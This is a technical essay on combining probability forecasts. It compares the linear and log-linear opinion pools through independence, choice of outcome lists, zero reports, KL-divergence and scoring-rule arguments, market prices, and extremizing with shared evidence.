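People often agree that two events are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change the probability they give the other. Russell and colleagues describe a company board considering an anvil factory and a balloon factory. Half the board gives the anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and the balloon factory 1/3. The other half reverses the figures. Everyone thinks the two results are independent, so everyone gives a probability of 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 that exactly one factory succeeds.

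A stockbroker offers the board a bet for $20,000 that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. The linear pool for this event is 5/9, which makes the bet worth about $20,560, so the board accepts. If the anvil factory then fails, the stockbroker offers a second bet for $18,000 that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory also fails. The members' views about the balloon factory have not changed, and their average probability that it fails is one half. The second bet therefore looks worth $18,500, and the board accepts again. The board has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory succeeds instead, the stockbroker offers a matching second bet.

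The linear pool had destroyed the independence that everyone believed in. For two people who think that X and Y are independent, the linear pool's probability of both events differs from the product of its separate probabilities by

w₁ · w₂ · [P₁(X) − P₂(X)] · [P₁(Y) − P₂(Y)]

For the board, this is ½ × ½ × ⅓ × (−⅓) = −1/36. The difference disappears only if the two agents agree about one of the events or one agent has all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this result to work by Robert Laddaga and by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner.

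The log-linear pool gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of ¼, so the factories remain independent. But it gives exactly one success a probability of only ½, while every member gives it 5/9. The board would value the first bet at $18,500 and turn it down. Refusing protects the board from the stockbroker, but every member thinks the bet is good. If one half of the board is right about both factories, the refusal is a mistake, because the probability is 5/9 whichever half it is. If the truth lies between the two views, the members agreed on 5/9 for opposite reasons, and their agreement should carry little weight.

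Researchers appear to disagree about whether the log-linear pool preserves independence. Razafindralambo and colleagues list this among its properties, while Dietrich and List, as well as Elkin and Pettigrew, deny it. A distinction in Koliander and colleagues' survey probably explains the disagreement. If the outcomes are all combinations of two variables' values, and everyone's distribution is a product of one distribution for each variable, the log-linear pool is also such a product. Pooling each variable separately then gives the same answer as pooling them together. Elkin and Pettigrew remark that a group's probability for heads on a coin toss should not depend on what its members think about global temperatures. Under the log-linear pool, it doesn't if all members consider the two unrelated.

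Two events that each person considers independent can become dependent in the log-linear pool. With a fair die, rolling an even number is independent of rolling a multiple of three. Suppose a second person thinks the die is loaded, with a probability of 0.30 for a two, 1/30 for a four and 1/6 for each other number. The two events are still independent for this person, since a six has probability 1/6, which is ½ × ⅓. But the log-linear pool gives a six a probability of 0.173, while the product of its probabilities for an even number and a multiple of three is 0.166. This can happen only with at least five outcomes. With four, any two independent events that are neither certain nor impossible place one outcome in each cell of a two-by-two table, and the log-linear pool then preserves their independence.

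Russell and colleagues use Wagner's die example to argue that preserving such accidental independence has little value. Dietrich and List agree, and suggest preserving only independence that reflects causal structure. The log-linear pool partly does this, but two causes that everyone considers independent may become dependent after pooling if the beliefs also cover their common effect. Members may disagree more about the effect for some combinations of causes than for others, and the combinations with more disagreement lose probability.

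### Choosing the list of outcomes

Defenders of the log-linear pool can reply that it requires a privileged list of outcomes, and that the examples above change the list. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, define the pool only relative to a specified list for this reason. Pooling each outcome separately against its complement does not remove the need to choose a list, because the resulting probabilities may not sum to 1. In the first example, this method would give A 0.50 and B and C 0.214 each, for a total of 0.93. A group that sold a £1 ticket on each outcome at those prices would collect 93p and pay out £1.

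Some problems come with a list of outcomes. A jury decides between guilty and not guilty, and an election has a fixed set of candidates. For a continuous quantity, the natural choice is to treat each value as a separate outcome, and the log-linear pool then does not depend on the scale used to measure the quantity. Changing the scale multiplies each individual density at a given point by the same factor, and because the weights sum to one, the pooled density is multiplied by that factor too.

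Even then, a client may care only about a threshold. The two experts from earlier have normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 4. If the client asks how likely the quantity is to exceed 3, pooling the densities gives 0.16, while pooling the experts' probabilities for that event, 0.001 and 0.84, gives 0.08. If only the threshold matters and no more evidence will arrive, there is a good case for pooling the event probabilities, because disagreement over distinctions that don't affect the decision can only distort the result.

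Merging outcomes before pooling is a mistake if later evidence may distinguish between them. In the first example, if the experts learn that C is false, their probabilities for A become 0.56 and 0.83, and the log-linear pool is 0.71. Updating the pool over A, B and C gives the same figure, but updating a pool that has already merged B and C does not.

In other cases, the list is arbitrary. An inquiry into a plane crash could list "mechanical failure" as one cause or split it into twenty. With the finer list, the total pooled probability of mechanical failure falls as the members disagree more about which part failed. Different users also need different lists. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only rain and no rain, whereas a flood manager needs to separate heavy rain from light. The group can check how much the choice matters by calculating Z_M for each event it might merge.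 If the values are all close to one, the choice makes little difference.

Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the list of outcomes can also affect how much of the evidence the pool reflects. If two people with the same initial opinions watch different tosses of the same coin, the log-linear pool of their probabilities for whole sequences of tosses matches what they would believe after sharing all they saw. Pooling their probabilities for the coin's bias instead gives the same result as using only half of the combined data.

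Dietrich and List see two practical advantages in marginalisation. A panel can deal with one event at a time, and nobody can change the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda. Under the log-linear pool, if A, B and C in the first example were snow, hail and neither, adding hail to the agenda would raise the pooled probability of snow from 0.50 to 0.56. The log-linear pool therefore prevents people from influencing the result through the timing of evidence but lets them influence it through the wording of the questions, while the linear pool does the reverse.

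Dietrich and List nevertheless reject marginalisation as a general requirement. They see no reason why a group's probability for an artificial combination such as "snow or wind" should depend only on its members' probabilities for that combination, and not on what they think about snow and wind separately. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* drops the assumption that a group interested in rain and in a rise in interest rates must also care about the probability of one or the other. In a companion paper, Dietrich and List (2013) propose that groups first pool their probabilities for "basic" events and then let the results constrain the probabilities of "derivative" ones. Under a variety of assumptions, this leads to the linear pool for the basic events, so privileging some events does not in itself support the log-linear pool.

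Russell and colleagues put consistent updating first, because a group without it can lose money as the board did. They conclude that marginalisation is hopeless and that a group's probability for one event must depend to some extent on its members' other opinions. Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that external Bayesianity is always desirable, for much the same reason as Yang, and think that no pooling rule suits every occasion. Their position seems the most reasonable. Losing marginalisation matters little when the problem supplies the list of outcomes and the group will keep receiving shared evidence, but it is a serious defect for a panel that publishes one set of probabilities for readers to merge as they please.

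### One zero removes an outcome

Zero raised to any positive power is zero. If one person gives an outcome no chance, the log-linear pool gives it none either, however many others disagree and however little weight that person has. A probability close to zero can have nearly the same effect. Suppose nine people give an event a probability of 0.9 and a tenth, with equal weight, gives it much less:

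| Tenth person's probability | Linear pool | Log-linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| One in a million | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| One in a trillion | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

If nine people in a group of ten each report a probability of 0.9, the tenth has to report odds of less than about one in 390 million to bring the pooled probability below one half. In a group of two, a much less extreme report is enough. For example, reports of 0.9 and one in a million pool to 0.003.

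Few people can justify probabilities very close to 0 or 1, but the log-linear pool is sensitive to them. If one person says 99.99% and another says 0.01%, the equally weighted pool is 50%. If the first person says 99.9999% instead, the pool rises to 91%. If they say 100% and 0%, each outcome has a zero from one of them and the pool is undefined. A dishonest member can exploit this sensitivity, which is a particular danger in networks.

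A veto is desirable when a zero records something someone has learned. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people with the same initial probabilities for two coin tosses: 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails and 1/6 for each mixed sequence. One sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. Only heads followed by tails has a positive probability in both updated distributions, so the log-linear pool correctly gives it a probability of one. The linear pool still gives two heads and two tails 1/3 each, although the first person has ruled out two tails and the second has ruled out two heads. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that a rule based on harmonic means also gets this right. It would also be easier for the two people to say what they had seen than to report a probability for every sequence.

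If members assign zero only to outcomes they know are false, their zeros can never rule out every outcome, because nobody can know that the true outcome is false. If the zeros do rule out every outcome, at least one member must have assigned zero without that knowledge. A person may have rounded down a small probability or failed to imagine how something could happen, and a computer model that counts past cases may assign zero to anything absent from its records.

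The usual fix for zero reports is to raise every probability below some minimum, say 0.01, to that minimum and then rescale. This caps each person's influence, but the choice of minimum can affect the pool more than the reports do. If two people say 0.9 and 0, a minimum of 0.01 gives a pool of 0.23, while a minimum of 0.001 gives 0.09. Blending each report with a small share of the uniform distribution also removes zeros, but the result depends on how the group lists the outcomes. An event divided into ten outcomes gets ten times as much of the added probability as an undivided event.

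Setting a minimum probability can also make the result depend on whether the group pools or updates first. Suppose two doctors put the probability of a disease at 0.6 and 0.005, the minimum is 0.01, and a test with a likelihood ratio of 3 comes back positive. If they pool first, raising 0.005 to 0.01, the final probability is 0.27. If they update first, the second doctor's probability rises to about 0.015, so the minimum no longer applies and the final probability is 0.21. The group can avoid this by applying the minimum once, to everyone's initial opinions, and using Bayes' rule without a minimum after that.

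Another repair is a compromise between the log-linear and linear pools, such as averaging the square roots of the probabilities, which Koliander and colleagues' survey includes. This rule pools 0.9 and 0 to 0.34, but it is not externally Bayesian. If the experts are available, asking why someone reported zero takes little effort. A person who has evidence can share it so that everyone can update on it, and a person who only meant "very unlikely" can give a positive probability.

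## The pool as the best compromise under a scoring rule

A decision analyst can also choose a rule for scoring the group's distribution and find the distribution that scores best. Ali Abbas's *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* takes this approach, with a score based on the KL divergence between the group's distribution and each expert's. Because the KL divergence is not symmetric, there are two versions of the problem. One leads to the log-linear pool and the other to the linear pool.

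### The two directions

Let q be a candidate for the group's distribution, and suppose first that q is correct. The report pᵢ then has an expected loss of KL(q‖pᵢ) in logarithmic score. The weighted average of the experts' losses is

w₁·KL(q‖p₁) + … + wₙ·KL(q‖pₙ) = sum over x of q(x) · [ln q(x) − w₁ ln p₁(x) − … − wₙ ln pₙ(x)]

Let p be the log-linear pool. By definition, the weighted average of the experts' log probabilities at x is ln p(x) + ln Z, so the right-hand side equals

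KL(q‖p) − ln Z

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The experts' reports would therefore be least wrong on average if the log-linear pool were the correct distribution.

Now suppose instead that one of the experts is correct, and that wᵢ is the probability that it is expert i. The expected loss from using q is the weighted average of KL(pᵢ‖q). Let m be the linear pool, and split ln[pᵢ(x)/q(x)] into ln[pᵢ(x)/m(x)] + ln[m(x)/q(x)]. The second part is the same for every expert, so averaging over the experts replaces pᵢ with m:

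w₁·KL(p₁‖q) + … + wₙ·KL(pₙ‖q) = w₁·KL(p₁‖m) + … + wₙ·KL(pₙ‖m) + KL(m‖q)

Here q appears only in the last term, so the linear pool gives the smallest expected loss.

The names for the two directions vary. Razafindralambo and colleagues call the divergence from the pool to the experts "reverse", while Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, call it "forward". Vecer (2026), in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility*, uses "candidate-first" and "expert-first" instead. Ortega (2024), in *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, compares the two directions to the logical operations AND and OR. The comparison suits the pools because an outcome needs support from every expert to get substantial probability in the log-linear pool, but from only one in the linear pool.

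The direction matters most for rare events. With equally weighted reports of 0.5 and 0.001, the losses are as follows.

| Group's probability | Experts' average loss if the group is correct | Group's average loss if one expert is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear pool, 0.031 | 0.316 | 0.546 |
| Linear pool, 0.2505 | 0.649 | 0.212 |

Choosing the wrong pool adds 0.333 to the loss in both columns because, by the two identities, the extra loss is KL(m‖p) in each.

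The expert-first problem seems more natural, because a group that chooses a report cares about the loss from its own report and has no obvious reason to care how badly the experts would do if the group were right. The candidate-first problem is easier to defend once we know what its minimum value, −ln Z, means.

### What the remainder measures

Abbas also proposes a "goodness-of-fit" measure of how well each pool characterises the experts' distributions and performs under the scoring function. The identities above give natural measures of this kind, the losses that remain when the group chooses the best possible distribution. For the log-linear pool, the remaining loss is −ln Z. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, Z = √(0.3 × 0.8) + √(0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.864, so the loss is about 0.146 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

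The remainder, −ln Z, grows with the experts' disagreement, which rescaling the pool hides. For two equally weighted normal distributions of variance 1, it is the squared distance between the means divided by 8, which gives 2 nats for the earlier pair centred on 0 and 4. A panel that publishes a log-linear pool could also publish −ln Z, so that readers can tell whether the experts agreed or the pool is a compromise between differing views.

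The linear pool's remainder, the weighted average of KL(pᵢ‖m), is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For 0.3 and 0.8 it is about 0.133. Vecer notes that it cannot exceed −(w₁ ln w₁ + … + wₙ ln wₙ), which is 0.69 for two equally weighted experts. The log-linear remainder has no upper limit and is infinite when every outcome gets probability zero from at least one expert.

The quantity −ln Z is also linked to the problem of telling two hypotheses apart. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.8, each equally likely beforehand, and someone guesses which it is after n tosses. The best guess is wrong with probability at most Zⁿ/2, because the smaller of two numbers never exceeds their geometric mean. After 20 tosses this bound is 0.027. Choosing the weights that minimise Z gives the tightest bound, and the resulting −ln Z is the Chernoff information. Balsubramani (2026), in *Information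 from coincidences*, extends this interpretation to any number of distributions. In experiments with language models, the gap between the normalising constants of the arithmetic and geometric pools separated groups of prompts whose predictions for the next word agreed from groups whose predictions conflicted.

Balsubramani also proves that the remainder, −ln Z, adds up across independent questions and never rises when outcomes merge. For reports of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), it is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, but merging the last two outcomes lowers it to zero. Values of −ln Z are therefore comparable only between questions with similar lists of outcomes.

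### The same gain whatever happens

Taking logarithms of the log-linear pool's definition gives

ln p(x) = w₁ ln p₁(x) + … + wₙ ln pₙ(x) − ln Z

The left-hand side is the pool's logarithmic score if x happens, and the weighted sum on the right is the experts' average score. The pool therefore beats the experts' average by exactly −ln Z, whichever outcome occurs. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the scores are:

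| Report | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.204 | −0.357 |
| 0.8 | −0.223 | −1.609 |
| Experts' average | −0.714 | −0.983 |
| Log-linear pool, 0.567 | −0.567 | −0.837 |
| Linear pool, 0.55 | −0.598 | −0.799 |

The log-linear pool gains 0.146 whether or not the event happens. The linear pool gains 0.116 if the event happens and 0.185 if it does not, so it guarantees only 0.116. No report can guarantee a larger gain than the log-linear pool. Probabilities sum to one, so any other distribution gives at least one outcome a lower probability than the log-linear pool does, and it gains less if that outcome occurs.

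In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden illustrate the result with an example about subcontracting. Suppose a client pays a consultant £100 per nat of logarithmic score, plus a fixed fee that keeps the payment positive. The consultant knows nothing about the subject, and hires the two people, paying each half of what the client would have paid for that person's report. If the consultant reports a probability of 0.567, they keep £14.61 whether or not the event happens.

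The guarantee also explains why the log-linear pool of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) gives A more than the 0.5 on which both experts agree. A consultant who reports 0.5 for A earns nothing if A happens, because the experts' average score is the same. To earn something whatever happens, the consultant must move some probability from B and C to A. Reporting the linear pool earns 0.223 if B or C happens and nothing if A does, while reporting the log-linear pool earns 0.105 in all three cases.

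Both experts would object to this trade, because each expects the linear pool, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), to score about 0.006 higher than the log-linear pool. For reports of (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) and (0.5, 0.001, 0.499), the difference is 0.60. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, argues that a distribution cannot count as the aggregate of several people's beliefs if they all expect some alternative to be more accurate. For coherent experts and any of the usual measures of accuracy, only linear pools meet this condition. On a yes-or-no question the log-linear pool meets it too, because it always lies between the lowest and highest reports and so equals a linear pool with different weights (0.466 and 0.534 for reports of 0.3 and 0.8). With more outcomes, the objection is strong for a committee, whose members would all vote to replace the log-linear pool, but weaker for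 a consultant who doesn't take either expert's probabilities at face value.

The pool is guaranteed to score at least as well as the experts do on average, but it can still score badly. If one expert reports 0.01 and another reports 0.99, the pool is 0.5 and beats their average score by 1.61 nats, a large gain. But someone who knew nothing and reported 0.5 would have done just as well. If the experts agree on a wrong answer, the pool is equally wrong and the gain is zero.

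The pool can also do persistently worse than the best expert. If events that receive reports of 0.3 and 0.8 happen 80% of the time, the pool scores on average 0.121 less per question than the expert who says 0.8, however long the series continues. Finally, the pool maximizes the guaranteed gain but not necessarily the expected gain. For the same pair of reports, the linear pool has the higher expected score whenever the event's true probability is below about 0.56. A consultant with good reason to believe the probability is that low could do better than the max-min report.

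### A pool for every scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is proper, and so is the quadratic rule, which penalises squared error and which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. Neyman and Roughgarden show that every proper scoring rule has a matching pool with the same kind of guarantee.

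For a yes-or-no question, the recipe uses the difference between a forecaster's score if the event happens and the score if it does not. This difference shows how much the forecaster has at stake. The group chooses the report whose difference equals the weighted average of the experts' differences. Under the logarithmic rule, a report of p has the difference

ln p − ln(1 − p)

which is the log-odds, so the matching pool is log-linear. Under the quadratic rule, the difference is

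−(1 − p)² + p² = 2p − 1

and averaging it is the same as averaging the probabilities, so the matching pool is linear. Other rules give other pools. The spherical rule divides the probability of what happened by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, and its pool of 0.3 and 0.8 is about 0.536.

The guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of a proper rule. Let q be the matching report, at which the group and the average expert have the same amount at stake. The group's lead over the average expert is then the same whether or not the event happens. This lead cannot be negative, because if q were the correct probability, a proper rule would give q at least as high an expected score as any expert's report. No other report can guarantee a larger lead. Such a report would score higher than q whether or not the event happened, so someone who believed q would do better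 to report something else, which contradicts the definition of a proper rule. With more than two outcomes, the group's lead is the same for every outcome to which the pool gives a positive probability.

Under the quadratic rule, the linear pool's penalty is lower than the experts' average penalty by the weighted variance of the reports. For equally weighted reports of 0.3 and 0.8, this difference is 0.25² = 0.0625. The experts' average penalty is 0.265 if the event happens and 0.365 if it does not, and the linear pool's is 0.2025 or 0.3025. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends several results on the linear pool from squared error to a large family of scores, including a standard one for continuous quantities. In this family too, the average divergence between pairs of forecasts matters for how the linear pool performs.

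The guarantee can fail when the pool and the scoring rule don't match. If experts report 0.5 and 0.001 and the event happens, their average quadratic penalty is 0.624. The linear pool's penalty is 0.562, but the log-linear pool's is 0.940, much worse than the experts' average. The linear pool never does worse than the experts' average even under the logarithmic rule, which doesn't match it, because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean.

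Neyman and Roughgarden suggest choosing the scoring rule according to which differences in probability matter. A governor preparing for a hurricane might do nothing at a probability of 0.1%, prepare substantially at 1% and order an evacuation at 10%. The logarithmic rule treats these probabilities as very different, and the matching log-linear pool combines forecasts of 0.1% and 20% into 1.6%, while the linear pool gives about 10%. A consultant looking for the closest races in an election has little reason to distinguish 0.1% from 1%, so the quadratic rule and the linear pool may suit that task better.

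The low pooled probability is an improvement only if the model that gives 0.1% has better information than the one that gives 20%, which the theorem doesn't establish. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that a calibrated model needs good evidence to give such a low probability, but a badly calibrated one may be overconfident. There is also some tension in letting the scoring rule determine the pool, because every proper rule rewards people for reporting their actual belief. A consultant who has a view about how the experts reached their numbers should therefore report the same probability under any proper rule. The matching pool is for someone who has no such view and wants protection against the worst case.

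The same theorem shows a weakness in paying experts by their scores. If a client pays both people by the logarithmic rule, they can agree beforehand to report 0.567 each. Their combined score then rises by 2 × 0.146 = 0.292 whatever the outcome, and the client never learns that they disagreed. Neyman and Roughgarden credit Chun and Shachter with an earlier proof that, on a yes-or-no question, a client who pays every expert by the same proper rule cannot prevent such collusion.

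### Experts whose probabilities do not add up

People's probabilities for a list of outcomes do not always sum to one. Pettigrew imagines two influenza experts who consider whether the next pandemic will occur in a given year. Amira assigns 0.5 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", while Benito assigns 0.2 to "yes" and 0.6 to "no". A group could correct each expert's figures and then pool them, or pool the raw figures and then correct the result.

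One correction replaces each person's figures with the nearest coherent probabilities by squared distance, which adds the same amount to both. Amira's become 0.7 and 0.3, and Benito's become 0.3 and 0.7. Another uses a version of the KL divergence for numbers that need not sum to one, which multiplies both of a person's figures by the same factor. Amira's then become 0.83 and 0.17, and Benito's become 0.25 and 0.75.

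With weights of 0.4 for Amira and 0.6 for Benito, the log-linear pool with multiplicative correction gives "yes" a probability of 0.496 whether the group corrects or pools first. The linear pool with additive correction gives 0.46 in either order. The order matters when the methods are mixed. The linear pool with multiplicative correction gives 0.48 if the group corrects first and 0.44 if it pools first.

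Pettigrew proves that these are the only pairings that work within a broad family of divergences, the additive Bregman divergences. The result for the log-linear pool requires measuring the divergence from the coherent probabilities to the incoherent ones. No divergence in the family is compatible with the log-linear pool when measured in the other direction. The results do not favour either pool by themselves, so Pettigrew presents them as extensions of other arguments. Someone who has a reason to use the KL divergence gains a reason to use the log-linear pool, and vice versa.

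### Prices in a betting market

A market can produce a log-linear pool without anyone calculating one. Suppose traders buy and sell tickets that pay £1 if an event happens, and that a gain of y pounds has a utility of −exp(−y/t), where t is the trader's tolerance for risk. With this exponential utility, a trader's willingness to take a given bet does not depend on wealth. Maximising expected utility at a price of π per ticket, trader i buys

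tᵢ · (log-odds of pᵢ − log-odds of π)

tickets, and sells if this number is negative. Every purchase needs a seller, so the numbers must sum to zero. The log-odds of the price must therefore be the average of the traders' log-odds, weighted by risk tolerance. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief Through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, identified this match between market prices and the log-linear pool.

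If the two people who believe 0.3 and 0.8 each have a risk tolerance of £100, the price is about 57p and the first sells the second about 112 tickets. If the second person's tolerance is £300 instead, the price rises to about 70p. *Whom should we believe?* derives the same kind of weighting for a group that shares risks, with each person's influence proportional to their risk tolerance.

The result depends on the utility function. According to *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017), prices equal the traders' mean belief if and only if their common utility function is logarithmic. Exponential and logarithmic utility thus give the same two pools as the two directions of the KL divergence.

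Pennock and Wellman argue that the market gives a foundation in decision theory for the "expert weights" of a pool. Their argument explains where weights could come from, but not why a group should trust them, since a bold trader with poor information moves the price more than a cautious one with good information. The calculation also assumes that traders learn nothing from the price, although a price of 57p might well lead someone whose probability was 0.8 to reconsider.

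### When every member of a composite gains

Lee and colleagues instead use the log-linear pool to study how several agents could combine into one. They represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours more. If x happens, agent i's welfare is ln pᵢ(x). The composite agent's distribution is the log-linear pool of its members' distributions, and a member gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher when outcomes follow the pool than when they follow its own distribution. Their aim is to describe competing tendencies inside neural networks, but the results hold for any set of distributions.

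This gain differs from the one that Neyman and Roughgarden guarantee. They compare the pool's score with the experts' average score for the same outcome, whereas Lee and colleagues keep one member's scoring function fixed and change how often each outcome occurs.

With two outcomes, a member whose probability for the first is xᵢ gains

(x − xᵢ) · log-odds of xᵢ

where x is the pooled probability. For 0.3 and 0.8, both members lose, by 0.23 and 0.32, because the pool makes each one's favoured outcome less frequent. If both probabilities are on the same side of one half, such as 0.6 and 0.8, the less confident member gains 0.04 and the more confident one loses 0.12. Lee and colleagues prove that two members with different beliefs can never both gain.

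With three outcomes, all members can gain from pooling. In one construction, the members share a favourite outcome and each gives a modest probability to a private one. For example, suppose one member's probabilities are (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) and the other's are (0.899, 0.001, 0.1). Each nearly rules out the other's private outcome, so the log-linear pool gives the shared favourite 0.978 and both members gain 0.13. The linear pool leaves the favourite at 0.899 and splits the rest equally, so both lose 0.23. A linear pool of different distributions can never benefit every member, because averaging spreads probability out and makes the weighted average of the members' gains negative.

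Lee and colleagues show that for some sets of agents, no positive weights in a log-linear pool let all of them gain. An agent that is itself a log-linear pool can gain from joining a larger group while one of its components loses.

The result depends heavily on treating probabilities as preferences. Under this measure, a member who gives the outcomes 0.6 and 0.4 would be happiest if the first outcome always happened, although its own distribution has the second happen 40% of the time. A forecaster who says there is a 60% chance of rain has no such preference, so the theorem is no reason to expect a panel of experts to benefit from log-linear pooling in this sense.

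## Independent evidence, shared evidence and the sum of the weights

The scoring arguments take the experts' probabilities as given. A Bayesian who knew how the experts arrived at them could draw quite different conclusions from the same reports.

Suppose two experts start from even odds, look at some evidence and both report 0.8. Each now has odds of 4, so each has seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If they saw the same evidence and read it the same way, the second report adds nothing and the answer is 0.8, which is also the log-linear pool. If their evidence was independent given the truth, the likelihood ratios multiply, giving odds of 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of about 0.94. In an intermediate case, both experts have seen one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, and each has also seen a private piece with a ratio of 2. Counting each piece once gives odds of 2 × 2 ×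 2 = 8, a probability of about 0.89.

One formula covers all three cases. Let ℓᵢ be expert i's log-odds, and let c be the log-odds that the experts' common starting point and shared evidence would justify on their own. Adding up n experts' log-odds counts c n times instead of once, so

correct log-odds = ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ − (n − 1)·c

In the three cases, c is ln 4, 0 and ln 2. The formula assumes that the experts weigh their evidence correctly and that their private evidence is independent given the truth.

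### The multiplicative pool

When c is zero, the formula gives the multiplicative pool. For any number of outcomes, it multiplies the reports and rescales:

p(x) = p₁(x) · … · pₙ(x) / Z

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this rule "upco" and trace the two-outcome version to an 1857 article by George Boole. They defend it as a way to update on learning someone else's probability. If one doctor is 97% sure that a treatment is right and another is 96% sure, the rule moves both above 99.8%, because it is very unlikely that both have misjudged the case so badly. If two friends are each 60% sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay, the rule moves them to 69%, while the log-linear pool would leave them at 60%, as if their agreement were no evidence.

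Dietrich and List derive the rule from the axiom that, when only one member learns the evidence, updating that member's report before pooling should give the same result as updating the pool. Any report can be treated as a uniform distribution updated on private evidence whose likelihoods are proportional to that report. Applying the axiom to one member after another shows that the pool must be the product of the reports times a fixed function g, which is the pool of n uniform distributions.

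To choose g, suppose that everyone has the same prior p₀ and nobody has learned anything. The pool should then be p₀, so g has to cancel all but one of the n copies:

p(x) = p₁(x) · … · pₙ(x) / [p₀(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · Z]

The correction can change the result a great deal. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone knows nothing about Bob's birthday, and Alice says it is either 8 April or 9 April, with probability one half each. Pooling their probabilities for "8 April" against "any other day" without the correction gives 1/365, so Alice's information has no effect. Dividing by the prior odds of 1/364 gives the right answer, one half.

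If the members' priors differ, Dietrich and List suggest combining the two rules. The group first pools the priors log-linearly, since these reflect different readings of the same background information, and then multiplies in each member's private evidence. Suppose two doctors began with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 and now both report 0.8. The pooled prior odds are √(3/7 × 1) ≈ 0.65 and the likelihood ratios of their evidence are 9.3 and 4, so the final odds are about 24, a probability of 0.96.

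### Overlap and extremizing

Both rules belong to the family

pooled log-odds = w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ

with weights that sum to one for the log-linear pool and to n for the multiplicative pool. With equal weights, the sum of the weights is the extremizing factor, the number by which the pool multiplies the average log-odds. The two experts who share half their evidence need a factor of 1.5, since ln 8 = 1.5 × ln 4.

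If n experts all make the same report and a fraction r of their log-odds comes from information they have in common, the weights should sum to n − (n − 1)r. The following table applies this formula to experts who all report 0.8.

| Share in common | Two experts: sum of weights | Result | Ten experts: sum of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Nine tenths | 1.1 | 0.82 | 1.9 | 0.93 |
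| Half | 1.5 | 0.89 | 5.5 | 0.9995 |
| None | 2 | 0.94 | 10 | 0.999999 |

The overlap has only a moderate effect with two experts. With ten, the pooled belief is nearly certain if half of the evidence is shared, but has a one in fifteen chance of being wrong if nine tenths is shared.

One theoretical reason for extremizing is that experts who each hold only part of the evidence stay closer to their prior than someone with all of it would, and averaging their log-odds doesn't correct for this. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2017) likewise models forecasts through differences in what the forecasters know.

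But the pooled probability should move away from the common starting point, which need not be one half. Easwaran and colleagues describe three friends planning a day at the beach in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. Suppose the friends look for separate evidence about Saturday and each arrives at a probability of 0.7. Each has found evidence against sunshine, with a likelihood ratio of (7/3)/4 ≈ 0.58. Together, the three pieces of evidence reduce the odds from 4 to 0.79, which is a probability of 0.44. Any positive extremizing factor would leave the pooled probability of sunshine above one half, and a factor above one would raise it above 0.7.

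A fixed factor can also be wrong when the starting point is one half. If the two experts share evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 and report 0.8 and 0.5, the correct odds are 4 × 1/2 = 2, a probability of 0.67. Multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5 gives 0.74. The overlap is the same size as before, but the second expert's private evidence now points the other way.

Tammet and colleagues measured this problem in a simulation where both sources see one shared observation that is right 80% of the time, and each sees a private one that is right 75% of the time. The best equal weights are 0.6 each, a sum of 1.2, but they still leave a loss of 0.044 bits per question in logarithmic score (base 2). Most of this loss comes from the 16% of cases where both private observations contradict the shared one. If the shared observation favours "yes", each source has odds of 4 × 1/3 and reports 0.57.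 The correct odds are 4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, a probability of 0.31, so both sources lean towards the less likely answer and no positive weights can correct this.

The sum of the weights also depends on how well the experts judge their own evidence. If two experts have independent evidence but report twice the log-odds it supports, the correct sum is one, the same as for calibrated experts with identical evidence. If they report half the log-odds it supports, the correct sum is four. A sum estimated from past forecasts therefore reflects both overlap and overconfidence, so an analyst cannot conclude from a value near one that the experts all know the same things. When one source doubles its log-odds and the other halves them, the correct weights are ½ and 2, respectively. In the simulation, the best equal weights scored 0.280 bits per question more than always reporting one half, while the correct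 weights scored 0.380 bits more.

### Expert reports as data

The formula for the correct log-odds is a special case of the supra-Bayesian approach that Lindley favoured. Estimating the likelihood of each possible report is the difficult part, and multiplicative pooling avoids it by assuming simple likelihoods.

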